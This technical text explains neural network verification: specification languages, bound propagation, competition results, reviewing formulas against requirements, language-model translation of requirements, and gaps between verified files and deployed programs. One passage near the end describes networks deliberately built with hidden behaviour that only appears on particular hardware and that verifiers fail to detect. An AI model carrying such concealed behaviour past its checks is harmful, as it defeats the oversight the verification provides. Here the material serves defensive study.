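*Vehicle* (Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues, 2025) includes a specification short enough to show in full. A car drives along a straight road 6 metres wide while a changing crosswind pushes it sideways. A sensor measures the car's distance from the centre line with an error of up to 0.25 metres. A small network, g, takes the current reading x and the previous reading y, and outputs a change in sideways speed. The proof that the program keeps the car on the road requires one guarantee about the network.

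The formula means that if both readings are within 3.25 metres of the centre, then the network's output, plus twice the current reading, minus the previous reading, is between −1.25 and 1.25.

In symbols: for every x and y with |x| ≤ 3.25 and |y| ≤ 3.25,

| g( n(x), n(y) ) + 2x − y | < 1.25, where n(r) = (r + 4) / 8

The 3.25 metres are half the width of the road plus the sensor error. The function n is the preprocessing, which converts readings from −4 to 4 metres to a scale from 0 to 1. Without n in the formula, the author would have to state the property in terms of the converted readings a and b:

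for every a and b from 0.09375 to 0.90625: | g(a, b) + 16a − 8b − 4 | < 1.25

Both versions are correct, but an engineer who knows about roads can check only the first. Vehicle lets people write that version and translates it for the verifier, which searches for two readings that give a result of at least 1.25 or at most −1.25.

### Settling a query by hand

Suppose that c is the amount of frost, from 0 to 1, and that the network has two hidden units, h₁ and h₂:

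s₁ = 2c − 1, h₁ = ReLU(s₁)

s₂ = c + 1, h₂ = ReLU(s₂)

m = h₂ − h₁ − 0.25

The margin m is the score for "car" minus the score for the only other class. A counterexample is any c for which m is zero or less.

The crudest form of bound propagation calculates a range for each value in turn. Since s₁ lies between −1 and 1, h₁ lies between 0 and 1. Both s₂ and h₂ lie between 1 and 2. The margin therefore lies between 1 − 1 − 0.25 = −0.25 and 2 − 0 − 0.25 = 1.75. The lower end is negative, so the result is "unknown". The lower end is negative only because the calculation combines the smallest h₂, which occurs at c = 0, with the largest h₁, which occurs at c = 1.

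A better form keeps c in the expressions. Because s₂ is always positive, h₂ is exactly c + 1. The other unit is harder, because s₁ can be negative or positive and the graph of ReLU bends at zero. However, the graph never rises above the straight line between its end points, which runs from 0 at s₁ = −1 to 1 at s₁ = 1. The height of this line is (s₁ + 1) / 2, which equals c, so h₁ ≤ c. Therefore:

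m ≥ (c + 1) − c − 0.25 = 0.75

The margin is always positive, so the formula holds. The argument is easy to check, because a counterexample would need h₂ − h₁ ≤ 0.25, but the two bounds give h₂ − h₁ ≥ 1. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (Gokavarapu, 2025) proposes a verifier that stores such combinations of inequalities so that a separate program can confirm each one with exact fractions.

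In a large network, every unit like h₁ loosens the final bound a little, so the bound often falls below zero even when the property holds. The verifier can then split the range of c, as in the earlier one-pixel example. In the current example, after a split at c = 0.5, even the crude ranges are enough to prove the property.

The verifier can also split a unit into its two cases. When h₁ is off, c is at most 0.5 and m = c + 0.75. When it is on, c is at least 0.5 and m = 1.75 − c. The smallest margin is 0.75 in both cases, and this calculation is exact. Units like h₁, whose input can have either sign, are called unstable, and only unstable units need splitting. But k unstable units can produce up to 2ᵏ combinations of cases, which is more than a billion for 30 units.

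### Procedures and their costs

The table uses "sound" and "complete" as defined for verifiers at the start. Completeness for the first three procedures assumes a network made of linear operations and ReLU.

| Procedure | Sound | Complete | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMT search | Yes | Yes | Up to 2ᵏ cases for k unstable units |
| Mixed-integer programming | Yes | Yes | The same, so mostly for small networks |
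| Branch and bound | Yes | Yes | Many rounds of bound propagation, usually on a graphics processor |
| Bound propagation alone | Yes | No | A few passes through the network |
| Enumeration | Yes, if the list contains every possible input | Yes, under the same condition | One run of the component for each input |
| Attack-based search | Only if it never reports "holds" | No | Some hundreds or thousands of runs |
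| Statistical certification | No, it allows a small probability of error | No | One run for each sample |

Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) combines logical choices with arithmetic. The solver sets a unit to on or off, works out the consequences and, when it reaches a contradiction, records the choices responsible so that it never repeats that combination. The verifier NeuralSAT works this way.

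Mixed-integer programming represents each choice by a variable that must be 0 or 1. For the unstable unit above, with a as this variable, the constraints are:

h₁ ≥ 0, h₁ ≥ s₁, h₁ ≤ a, h₁ ≤ s₁ + 1 − a

If a = 0, the first and third constraints force h₁ to be 0. If a = 1, the second and fourth force it to equal s₁. General-purpose optimisation software can then search for the smallest margin.

Branch and bound calculates bounds first and splits only where they are too weak. With thousands of independent pixels, there are too many ways to split the inputs, so verifiers usually split the units. If a query has a single parameter, such as c in the brightness query, the verifier can split that parameter's range instead.

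For that query, enumeration may be even simpler. If the released software stores brightness in 256 levels, an increase of up to 0.2 allows only 52 different pictures, and running the component on all of them answers the query. Rotation requires checking far more pictures, as the VeriVis figures showed.

An attack-based search looks for a permitted input that makes the component fail. The usual method, projected gradient descent, starts from a permitted input and repeatedly changes it in the direction that lowers the margin, moving it back into the permitted range whenever it leaves. In the two-unit network, a search from c = 0.4 would move down to c = 0 and stop at a margin of 0.75, without finding a failure.

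In statistical certification, the team tests random values of c to bound the share that fail, with a stated level of confidence. If one permitted value in 1,000 fails, the probability that 3,000 independent samples all pass is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. So if all 3,000 pass, the team can claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 1,000 values fail. The claim depends on how the team draws the samples, and the remaining failures could all lie close together, for example at the thickest permitted frost. But the number of samples needed doesn't depend on the size of the network. Ladner and colleagues report that NNV and n2v, two verifiers from Vanderbilt University, include a related method called conformal prediction. NNV's developers say this method scales better to large networks and inputs but gives only probabilistic guarantees.

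To save computation, competition tools usually start with an attack, then propagate bounds, and split only if neither settles the query. In the 2026 results, SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that attacks and propagates bounds but never splits, found 1,007 counterexamples, which is 85% of the 1,182 found by the winner. It produced only 544 proofs, against the winner's 1,982. Most of the computation therefore goes into proving that no counterexample exists. Attacks also miss failures that someone has hidden well. On a benchmark designed to defeat attacks, SuperSimple found no counterexamples and the winner found 45.

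### What current verifiers can solve

VNN-COMP, the annual competition for these tools, gives each benchmark about six hours in total, so a benchmark with 100 queries can allow 3.6 minutes for each. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* lists α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and PyRAT as the top three. α,β-CROWN, which combines bound propagation with branch and bound on a graphics processor, won again in 2026, solving 3,164 of the 3,373 queries (94%) in the main track. Vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University produced in two months using an AI coding assistant, came second with 92%, and PyRAT came third with 79%.

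The table shows results for α,β-CROWN from 2026. Where time limits varied or the organisers gave only a total, the limit is an average.

| Benchmark | Parameters in the network | Inputs | Limit per query | Proved | Counterexample | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 30 | 20 s | 418 | 662 | 0 |
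| Indoor objects, moving camera | 0.5–7.4 million | 5,376 | 209 s | 93 | 6 | 1 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs, binary networks | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 480 s | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| VGG16 on ImageNet | 138 million | 150,528 | 1,200 s | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The overall figure of 94% is flattering, because almost a third of the queries come from the easy sentence benchmark. Without it, the share is 91%. The number of parameters also says little about difficulty. α,β-CROWN solved every query for VGG16, the largest network, but only 61.5% of those for the vision transformers, which are about 2,000 times smaller. (Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer queries. Since the designers had removed every query with a counterexample they could find,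 this benchmark would hardly expose a tool that reported "holds" too readily.)

The size of the permitted change matters more. In the benchmark with the moving camera, the camera shifts by as little as a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by 0.00025°. A 99% success rate for such changes is little evidence of how well verifiers would perform on frost up to the limit that humans tolerate. Some of the VGG16 queries also change only a single pixel.

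The selection of queries has the opposite effect for CIFAR-100 and the transformers. The designers removed the queries that simple bound propagation could already prove, so a team with ordinary test data should see fewer undecided results. Results from a researcher at RWTH Aachen University are a better guide for planning. He trained six image classifiers to be easy to verify and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, allowing changes of between 1 and 8 brightness levels per pixel and up to 1,000 seconds per image. About 5% of the 60,000 queries ran out of time, with shares for individual classifiers ranging from 1.3% to 14.3%. Few timeouts don't guarantee many proofs, since the classifier with the fewest timeouts had proofs for only 34.6% of its images.

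### How far this is from large language models

The transformers in the competition are the same kind of network as large language models, but they have only two or three layers, and their developers simplified the design to make verification possible. A language model with 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, is about 90,000 times larger than the larger of the two transformers. In the sentence benchmark, a separate model first converts each sentence to 30 numbers, and the proof covers only the small classifier that receives them, so it isn't a proof about a language model. Work on larger models is at an early stage. For instance, NeuralSAT's developers list a 2026 preprint, ZonoGPT, on verifying GPT models.

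Size is one obstacle, and another is that someone would have to write down what counts as a correct answer. Much of the research on language models therefore checks a system's planned actions instead of the network itself. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies of systems in which a language model chooses a sequence of actions, and concluded that none gives a formal guarantee of safety for a whole task. Translating language into formulas was a major weakness. On one benchmark, only 25% to 34% of the descriptions that language models translated into a formal planning language had the right meaning after translation.

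### Costing a plan

For an image classifier of moderate size, a team can estimate the cost before it starts. With 1,000 test images, eight transformations and a limit of five minutes per query, the most that verification can take is:

1,000 × 8 × 5 minutes = 40,000 minutes ≈ 28 days on one machine

The organisers measured a startup time of 5.6 seconds for α,β-CROWN, so starting the tool 8,000 times adds about half a day. Eight machines would finish in three and a half days.

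The actual time should be much shorter, because queries that finish early use only a small part of their five minutes. If 90% of the queries take ten seconds and the rest reach the limit, the total is less than four days. The team can test 50 images first to see which estimate is closer. Those 400 queries take at most about 33 hours and also show which transformations produce the most undecided results.

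Eight transformations form 28 pairs, and testing every pair on every image could take another 97 days. Splitting the range of c also multiplies the time if each part gets its own five minutes. With 100 parts per query, the 28 days would become more than seven years, so the five-minute limit should apply to the whole query. The team also has to repeat the work whenever it retrains the component. It could run attacks and bound propagation on every new version, and use the full five minutes per query only for versions it might release.

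## Checking that the formula says what the requirement says

A plan like the one above can waste weeks of computing time if the formula doesn't match the requirement. A verifier can't detect a mismatch, so people have to look for one, preferably before the long runs start.

### Two kinds of mismatch

An unsound formulation can hold although the component breaks the requirement, and an incomplete one can fail although the component meets it.

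One badly chosen correctness condition can cause both errors. Cheng, Schuster and Burton (2021), in *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures*, examine intersection over union, the usual score for how well a detector has placed a box around a pedestrian. It divides the area that the predicted and correct boxes share by the area that they cover together, so a perfect match scores 1. Suppose the correct box is 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, and the formula requires a score of at least 0.5. A predicted box that covers only the left 32 columns scores 3,200 / 4,000 = 0.8 and passes, but the car may treat the uncovered strip as free road and hit the person. A predicted box of 60 × 140 pixels around the whole pedestrian scores 4,000 / 8,400 ≈ 0.48 and fails, although a car that stays out of that box can't touch anyone. Cheng, Schuster and Burton instead require the predicted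 box to enclose the correct one. (A box around the entire picture would also pass, so the team needs another condition to limit its size.)

As with a search space of the wrong size, incompleteness is easy to notice because it produces counterexamples, but unsoundness has only indirect signs. Proofs may finish faster than expected, retraining may never change the result, or road tests may reveal failures on the kind of picture the proof was supposed to cover.

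Teams correct formulas that fail, because a failure blocks the release, and the correction usually weakens the formula. They have less incentive to recheck a formula that holds. After a few rounds, most of the remaining mistakes are likely to be unsound formulas, which can hold even when the software violates the requirement. A review should therefore examine formulas that hold at least as carefully as those that fail.

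### A flawed formula for frost

This invented requirement serves as an example: "By day and at night, the camera must recognise a car within half a second, even through frost, as long as a person could still recognise it."

The team has 1,000 photographs of cars and a classifier with ten classes. For photograph i, uᵢ is the thickest frost through which people still recognised the car. The team's first formula is:

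for every i from 1 to 1,000 and every c from 0.1 to uᵢ: f( T(xᵢ, c) ) = f(xᵢ)

The range starts at 0.1 because thinner frost is hardly visible. Each of the five checks below finds a problem with the formula, even though it looks reasonable.

### Restating the formula in plain words

Someone who hasn't read the requirement writes down what the formula means, and the requirement's author compares that description with the requirement. A person who already knows the requirement is likely to write what the formula should mean rather than what it does mean.

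For the frost formula, the restatement might be "For each of 1,000 photographs, adding frost between 0.1 and that photograph's limit never changes the component's label." The author wanted the component to recognise cars, but this sentence doesn't mention cars. It describes the "unchanged" condition, which the component also meets when it gives a car the same wrong label with and without frost. The team therefore changes the condition to f( T(xᵢ, c) ) = "car".

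The author should also judge a few concrete cases, because it is easy to skim a sentence like this and agree. A question such as "Is it acceptable for the software to label both the clear photograph and the frosted one 'ship'?" is much harder to misread.

### Checking what the search space contains

Any statement about every member of an empty set is true. If a car park is empty, "every car in it is red" and "every car in it is blue" are both true. A formula that holds for this reason is vacuously true, and looking for such formulas is called vacuity checking.

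Suppose 80 of the photographs show small, distant cars that people can recognise only through very thin frost. If uᵢ is 0.06, the formula covers only values that are at least 0.1 and at most 0.06, and no such values exist. There can be no counterexample, so the verifier correctly reports "holds" for a photograph it never tested. 80 of the 1,000 proofs are then empty, and they concern some of the cars that a component is most likely to miss.

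To test for an empty search space, the team removes the correctness condition from each query and runs the verifier to find any permitted input. It should find one immediately. If it reports that none exists, the search space is empty. In this case, the team can fix the problem by starting every range at 0, which also brings the clear photographs into the formula.

A non-empty search space can still lack the cases that led to the requirement. The team lists these cases from incident reports, the hazard analysis and the failures of earlier versions, then looks for each one in the search space. A real photograph taken through frost won't exactly equal T(xᵢ, c) for any c, so the team looks for a clear photograph of the same kind of scene, with a range that reaches the same thickness of frost. In the example, the list includes a dark car at night, but all 1,000 photographs show daylight. The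 team adds 200 night photographs and measures uᵢ for each.

### Running components whose verdict is known

Next, the team runs the verifier on a deliberately faulty component, which must fail, and an acceptable one, which must pass. This tests the files that the verifier reads, so it can reveal mistakes made after the author approved the wording.

Suppose an engineer has made the mistake from the previous section and joined the nine alternatives in the query with "and" instead of "or". A picture then counts as a failure only if every other class scores at least as high as "car". The table shows the verdicts for three stand-in classifiers, each of which gives the same scores for every picture.

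| Stand-in | Ship | Car | Each other class | Correct query | Query with "and" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers "ship", all else zero | 1 | 0 | 0 | Counterexample | Counterexample |
| Answers "ship", with "car" second | 5 | 4 | 1 | Counterexample | Holds |
| Answers "car" | 0 | 1 | 0 | Holds | Holds |

Only the faulty component with "car" in second place exposes the mistake. A team that tried only the simplest faulty component would see it fail as expected and conclude that the query was correct. Trying several components with different faults therefore helps. For example, one could work normally up to a frost of 0.5 and answer "ship" beyond that. If the formula holds for this component, the range of frost the formula covers stops too early.

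An acceptable component is harder to find, because nobody has a perfect car recogniser. To check a single query, the team can use the stand-in that always answers "car". If the stand-in fails, the query is wrong. But this test can't detect two queries that contradict each other, as when the regions around a "3" and a "5" both contained the same grey picture. The team has to check separately for overlaps between regions with different labels.

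The same stand-in would pass all 1,200 queries, although a camera that reports a car everywhere is useless. The fault is in the requirement, not the formula, because the requirement doesn't cover false alarms. The requirement's author has to add a second requirement to cover them, as SMIRK's team did for ghost braking.

### Inspecting counterexamples

When the real component fails, people should look at each counterexample as a picture and answer three questions:

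- Could the camera produce this picture? (Because of the embedding gap, the network may accept inputs that it never could.)
- Could a person still recognise the car?
- Could the wrong output lead to the hazard?

If any answer is "no", the formula may need correction.

Suppose one counterexample is a pickup that the component labels "truck" at a frost of 0.3. The braking software treats cars and trucks alike, so the author accepts either label. A failure is now a picture in which one of the other eight classes scores at least as high as both:

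(ship ≥ car and ship ≥ truck), or (bird ≥ car and bird ≥ truck), and so on for the other six classes

Every accepted excuse weakens the formula, so the team should record a reason for it that refers to the hazard and then run the faulty components again. If the formula holds, there are no counterexamples to inspect, but people can instead look at pictures with the thickest permitted frost and check that the required label is still reasonable.

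### Tracing each condition

Finally, the team matches each phrase of the requirement to a part of the formula.

| Phrase | Part of the formula | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| "By day and at night" | The photographs xᵢ | Covered after the team added night photographs |
| "recognise a car" | The label is "car" or "truck" | Covered |
| "within half a second" | None | Needs a timing test |
| "even through frost" | T and c | Covers only the frost that the program draws |
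| "as long as a person could still recognise it" | The limit uᵢ | Covered, if the human experiment was sound |

A formula about single pictures doesn't include time, so the team can't account for the missing phrase by editing the formula and has to measure how long the software takes to deliver a label. It also helps to trace each part of the formula back to the requirement. The lower limit of 0.1 in the first formula matched no phrase there, which would have been a reason to question the limit.

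*nl2spec* (Cosler, Hahn and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool that translates sentences into logic and includes this kind of tracing. The tool pairs each phrase with a piece of the formula, such as "do not hold at the same time" with "not (g0 and g1)". The user can then correct one pair instead of rewriting the whole formula.

Tracing can also reveal assumptions that neither the requirement nor the formula mentions. Cheng and colleagues made every predicted pedestrian box 1.9 times as wide and 1.2 times as high. Their safety argument claimed that the enlarged boxes enclose every labelled box in the training data, and that the training data faithfully represent the operating conditions. When they wrote this argument in logic, they couldn't derive that the enlarged boxes enclose every pedestrian, even with a very strong version of the second claim, because nobody had stated that the labelled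 boxes enclose the pedestrians. The frost formula depends on a similar assumption, that all 1,200 photographs really show cars.

After these checks, the formula is:

for every i from 1 to 1,200 and every c from 0 to uᵢ: f( T(xᵢ, c) ) is "car" or "truck"

### Translation by language models

Writing and reviewing formulas takes expert time, so several groups have tried to automate the translation with language models. In their survey of agent safety, Dantas and colleagues report that more than 90% of translations into temporal logic are syntactically correct, so a program can read them, but only 44.4% to 86.11% have the intended meaning. The original studies show that these figures, and the 25% to 34% quoted earlier for a planning language, should be interpreted with care.

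Temporal logic describes the order of events, using operators such as G for "always". Both ends of its accuracy range come from Cosler and colleagues. Five experts wrote 36 sentences that they thought would be hard for a model to translate, and at least nine were ambiguous. Codex, an OpenAI model from 2022, translated 16 correctly (44.4%) at the first attempt. With so few sentences, the true rate for similar ones could be anywhere from about 30% to 60%. After the researchers corrected the phrase pairs in up to three rounds, 31 of the 36 translations were correct (86.11%). The higher figure therefore measures the performance of a model working with an expert who could compare each result with the intended formula.

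A mistranslated formula can reject behavior that the requirement allows or accept behavior that it forbids. For "whenever a holds, b holds as well", the tool wrote G(a and b) instead of G(a implies b). If a is "there is frost" and b is "the label is car", the mistranslation requires permanent frost, so any day without frost violates it. Another sentence required b "in the next two steps" after a. The intended meaning was immediately or one step later, but the tool's formula required b exactly two steps later. If a is a pedestrian stepping into the road and b is braking, a car that brakes one step too late would satisfy that formula.

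The planning figures come from *Planetarium*, by Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (2024). They asked models to translate descriptions of simple tasks, such as stacking blocks, and used an algorithm to check whether each result was equivalent to the correct one. For GPT-4o, 96.1% of the results were readable and 94.4% had a solution, but only 24.8% were correct. About three quarters of the solvable results therefore described a different problem. Finding a solution does not show that the translation is correct, just as a result of "holds" does not show that the formula is correct. Gemma 2 27B achieved the higher figure, 34.2%, after extra training on the task. Many of the errors occurred because the models declared types for the objects although the supplied rules had none. Accuracy rose considerably when the check ignored this.

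Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of the planning figures as very low and that of the 90% figure as moderate. Three of them later rescreened the literature and judged that three of the studies on temporal logic did not meet the survey's criteria, because those studies involved no agent.

Newer results are better, but still not good enough to use without review. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) uses a language model to break a requirement into nested parts, then converts them into logic with fixed rules. All the formulas were syntactically valid, and 88.4% were correct. *LTLGuard* (2026) focuses on small models. It raised the share of valid formulas from Mistral-7B from 10.0% to 92.8%, but only 38.5% had the right meaning, compared with up to 78.6% for Qwen2.5-14B. The studies used different test sentences, so their figures can't be used to rank the methods.

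Even at 88.4% accuracy, the chance of translating ten requirements without a mistake is only about 29% if the errors are independent. Current models may well do better than the older ones in these studies. However, all four studies deal with sequences of events or with plans, and none tested whether a model could define a search space of pictures and a correctness condition. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends treating a model as an assistant that drafts specifications. People or other tools must then check that each draft is satisfiable, traces back to the requirements and agrees with the system's observed behaviour. The five checks above cover much of this, whether a person or a model wrote the formula.

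### Whether anyone can specify perception

Reviewers can compare a formula with a requirement only if the requirement is precise enough. Khlaaf and Ryan, in *Verification of the learned model*, doubt that requirements for perception can be. Both contributed to TIGARS, a collection of technical notes on gaps in the assurance of autonomous road vehicles. They write that the specifications of cameras and other sensors lack clear bounds and don't lend themselves to provable constraints. In their view, formal tools suit systems that have a full mathematical specification, which developers could also program by hand. Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications*, call this a chicken-and-egg problem, because verification needs a definition and people turned to machine learning because they lacked one.

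The usual substitute is to prove that the output stays the same near known data points. Khlaaf and Ryan object that meaningful regions are hard to define, that the regions in use are arbitrary and conservative, and that nobody can predict all future inputs. They conclude that it is unclear what safety claim such a proof supports. In an example from Geng and colleagues, which uses an aircraft collision-avoidance network in a head-on encounter, the regions around three reference points covered only 4.23% of the inputs for which the advice is "weak left".

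The human-based requirements of Hu and colleagues address two of these objections. The regions now have a meaning, because they are tied to a checklist of hazards, and their size is no longer arbitrary, because it is based on human performance. This shows that people can write precise requirements for part of a perception task and test real components against them. Even combined, though, such partial requirements may not cover "recognise every car", and future inputs remain unpredictable.

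Geng and colleagues try to widen the coverage by describing a class through the network's internal units. They record which units are on or off for known examples, then drop the units that the proof doesn't need. A pattern learned from the whole "weak left" region covered 32.43% of it. But the pattern comes from the component under test. If a network has learned to treat snow-covered cars as snowdrifts, the patterns for those cars will probably resemble the patterns for snowdrifts, and a proof about the pattern for cars won't reveal the mistake, so people still have to compare the pattern with the requirement.

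Burton proposes inferring that the component is acceptably safe from four categories of evidence, without expecting a proof for every input. The categories include measured failure rates, studies of the model's weaknesses and the effectiveness of safeguards during operation. Formal proofs of particular properties are one way to study weaknesses. Burton's approach gives some information about inputs that nobody listed in advance, but only if the test inputs are representative. The lower the tolerated failure rate, the more exact the estimate must be. Burton expects that for many applications the argument won't be convincing unless developers narrow the situations in which the system operates or accept that it will be available less often.

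These positions are compatible. Khlaaf and Ryan assert without proof that perception resists formalisation, but nobody has refuted them by producing a complete specification. Their question about what a proof supports can be answered when each part of the formula traces back to the requirement. In the frost example, the proof supports the claim that the component gives an acceptable label for each of 1,200 photographs at every permitted thickness of the frost generated by one program. Claims about any other car, or about frost that looks different, need the other kinds of evidence that Burton describes.

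## Checking that the proof holds for the software that is released

Suppose the verifier proves the corrected frost formula for all 1,200 photographs. It has examined a file, usually in ONNX format, and most verifiers treat the numbers in that file as exact. The car runs a different program, compiled for a particular chip, which rounds its results as it calculates. Cordeiro and colleagues call this difference the implementation gap, and point out that most publications assume that a guarantee about the file extends to the original network.

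The release depends on a statement about the program itself, written r from here on. The program may give slightly different answers when it runs twice on the same picture, so r(x) stands for the set of all labels it could give for x. The formula then becomes:

for every i from 1 to 1,200, every c from 0 to uᵢ and every label z in r( T(xᵢ, c) ): z is "car" or "truck"

*No Soundness in the Real World* defines the problem in much the same way. It calls a verifier theoretically sound if its proofs hold for the exact network, and practically sound if they hold for r.

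### Where the program and the file differ

| Source of the difference | Example |
|---|---|
| Conversion to ONNX | The original network extends a picture at its edges by repeating the last pixels, but the converted one adds black pixels. |
| Floating-point numbers | The function SoftSign divides x by 1 plus the size of x, so it should never fall as x rises. In 32-bit arithmetic it gives 0.9375 at x = 15 and about 0.9374999 at x = 15.000003. |
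| Order of summation | The program adds the same numbers as the verifier in a different order and gets a different total. |
| Parallel execution | A graphics processor splits a sum among many cores and adds their partial results in whatever order they arrive. |
| Automatic choice of algorithms | The software picks one of several methods for a convolution, depending on the workload, and each method rounds differently. |
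| Compression to small integers | A car score of 0.52x and a truck score of 0.48x both become 0.5x if the engineers round the weights to tenths. |
| Preprocessing outside the formula | The camera sharpens and compresses each picture before the network receives it, but the formula starts from stored pixel values. |

Cordeiro and colleagues describe most of these sources, and note that conversion to ONNX is still largely manual and that nobody verifies it. The SoftSign values come from *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025).

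A short sum shows why the order matters. The 32-bit numbers that most networks use have 24 binary digits of precision. From 16,777,216 (which is 2²⁴) up to twice that value, they can represent only even whole numbers, so adding 1 to 16,777,216 has no effect. The same three numbers therefore have two different totals:

(16,777,216 + 1) − 16,777,216 = 0

(16,777,216 − 16,777,216) + 1 = 1

In 64-bit arithmetic both orders give 1, so a developer's workstation and a car can disagree even if they add in the same order.

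Some verifiers allow for rounding by widening every range at both ends, which ensures that the range contains the exact result but not that it contains the program's result. If the verifier follows the second order, no step needs rounding, and it obtains a range from 1 to 1. The released program may follow the first order and return 0, which lies outside that range. If this total is the lead of "car" over the other labels, the verifier has proved a lead of 1 for a program that produces a tie. *No Soundness in the Real World* proves that ranges of this kind are reliable for the program only if the verifier can identify which order gives the lowest or highest total, and an ONNX file doesn't specify the order. Running the verifier in exact arithmetic wouldn't help either, because the program itself rounds.

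### Proofs that fail on real programs

*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) showed that the gap can invalidate proofs. Jia and Rinard trained classifiers for handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs and checked them with a complete verifier. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, can compute a convolution in several ways. For each one they tried, they found permitted pictures that the program mislabelled, although the verifier's output had ruled out such pictures. The networks were ordinary, but in these cases the correct label's score was so slightly ahead that rounding could reverse the result.

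A malicious developer can do more damage by building a network with hidden behaviour that a verifier can't detect if it neglects numerical precision. Zombori and colleagues built such networks, according to Cordeiro and colleagues. *No Soundness in the Real World* goes further and describes networks that behave normally in the exact model but mislabel most inputs on one particular combination of hardware and software. None of the verifiers it tested detected this behaviour. A team is unlikely to produce such a network by accident, so the danger is mainly in networks that come from someone else.

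Verifying the released code directly would be simplest. To test this approach, Manino and colleagues ran eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 C programs whose correct verdicts were known. The programs ranged from single functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave the correct verdict for 11% of the programs, a wrong one for 3%, and none for the rest. About one in five of the verdicts they reached was therefore wrong. The tools couldn't reliably check more than one layer at a time, and supplying them with explicit code for mathematical functions hardly improved the results.

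### The size of the measured effects

Cordeiro and colleagues quote two figures for the combined effect of such differences: 2.9% in accuracy when someone repeats a training run on another platform, and 6% across a whole image-recognition pipeline. Neither figure isolates the effect of rounding on a finished network.

*Problems and opportunities in training deep learning software systems* (Pham, Qian and colleagues, 2020) compared training runs that used the same data, algorithm and network. The runs produced different models, partly because training uses random numbers on purpose and partly because libraries such as TensorFlow add variation. A team could therefore see such differences without changing platforms. *Measuring Deep Learning Performance* (2026) reports that the deliberate randomness caused accuracy differences of up to 10.8% in that study. The hardware and software alone caused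 differences of up to 2.9% in overall accuracy and up to 52.4% in the accuracy on a single class.

Coakley, Kirkpatrick and Gundersen (2023) varied the platform in *Examining the Effect of Implementation Factors on Deep Learning Reproducibility*. They ran three experiments five times each on 13 hardware and four software environments, for 780 results. The environment alone changed accuracy by more than 6%.

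A team has to repeat the proof after every retraining, even with the same data and code, because the component may become much worse at recognising cars while its overall accuracy hardly changes.

The other figure concerns a finished network. In *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices*, Cidon, Pergament and colleagues (2020) used five phones to photograph the same pictures on a screen in a darkened room, then labelled all the photographs using one classifier with fixed weights. Its accuracy ranged from 59% to 64% depending on the phone, a difference of about five percentage points, which could be close to the quoted 6% before rounding.

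Accuracy hides most of the disagreement, though. For 14% to 17% of the pictures, the classifier was right about the photograph from at least one phone and wrong about the photograph from another. Cidon and colleagues looked for the causes by processing raw photographs in different ways:

- When they saved the photographs at three JPEG qualities, accuracy stayed between 54.0% and 54.5%, but 7.6% of the photographs got a correct label at one quality and a wrong one at another.
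- When they used four file formats, the share was 9.66%.
- When they converted the raw sensor data with two different programs, it was 14.11%.

They found no evidence that the phones' processors or operating systems contributed much. For a camera system, then, processing before the network is likely to matter more than rounding inside it. A team can include part of this processing in the proof by taking its test photographs with the camera and software it will release. The proof will still differ from conditions on the road, because the formula adds frost to a picture that the camera has already sharpened and compressed, whereas real frost is present before the camera does either.

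### Errors in the verifiers

A verifier is also a program and can contain bugs. VNN-COMP deducts 150 points for an incorrect result and awards 10 for a correct one. The table shows the incorrect results in the main track, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* and Ladner and colleagues. A dash means the tool did not take part.

| Tool | 2025, exact check | 2025, tolerance of one millionth | 2026 |
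|---|---|---|---|
| Agate | – | – | 955 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | 94 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 | 58 |
| SuperSimple | – | – | 14 |
| ACT | – | – | 10 |
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | 2 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | 1 |
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | 0 |

These numbers include cases in which a tool claimed a violation but supplied no valid counterexample, which is much less dangerous than a false proof. Such cases may explain many of the 955 results for Agate, an early prototype that received no credit for any counterexample. The 2025 columns show that the count is also sensitive to rounding. The total was 62 when the organisers accepted only counterexamples that violated the property exactly, and rose to 495 when they also accepted those that missed by up to one millionth. Some of the additional 433 may not be real errors, since a tolerance can make a true property look false.

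However, the count misses some false proofs. The organisers usually don't know the right answer, so they can reject a verdict of "holds" only when another tool finds a valid counterexample. If no tool finds one, the false proof earns points.

Two of the benchmarks address this problem. SoundnessBench includes hidden counterexamples that the usual attacks are unlikely to find, so any proof that rules one out must be false. SAT ReLU starts from 100 random logical formulas, of which 50 can be true and 50 can't. Its designer turned each formula into a small network that has a counterexample only if the formula can be true, so the correct verdict is always known. Before a team relies on a verifier, it can run it on both benchmarks with the version and settings it will use for the release. This can reveal a bug, but passing doesn't show that there are none, especially since the networks in both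 benchmarks are small and simple.

ACT, one of the competing tools, includes another check that needs little computation. It runs the network on sample inputs and tests whether each result falls within the range ACT calculated for it. A single result outside its range reveals a mistake.

### Replaying verdicts on the released build

The team runs each reported counterexample through the released build on the car's own hardware. If the label is wrong, the failure is real, however the verifier found it. If the label is right, the team needs to consider the case further, because two labels may be almost tied for this picture and another chip could produce a different one. The organisers of the 2025 competition found counterexamples that gave different outputs on different hardware.

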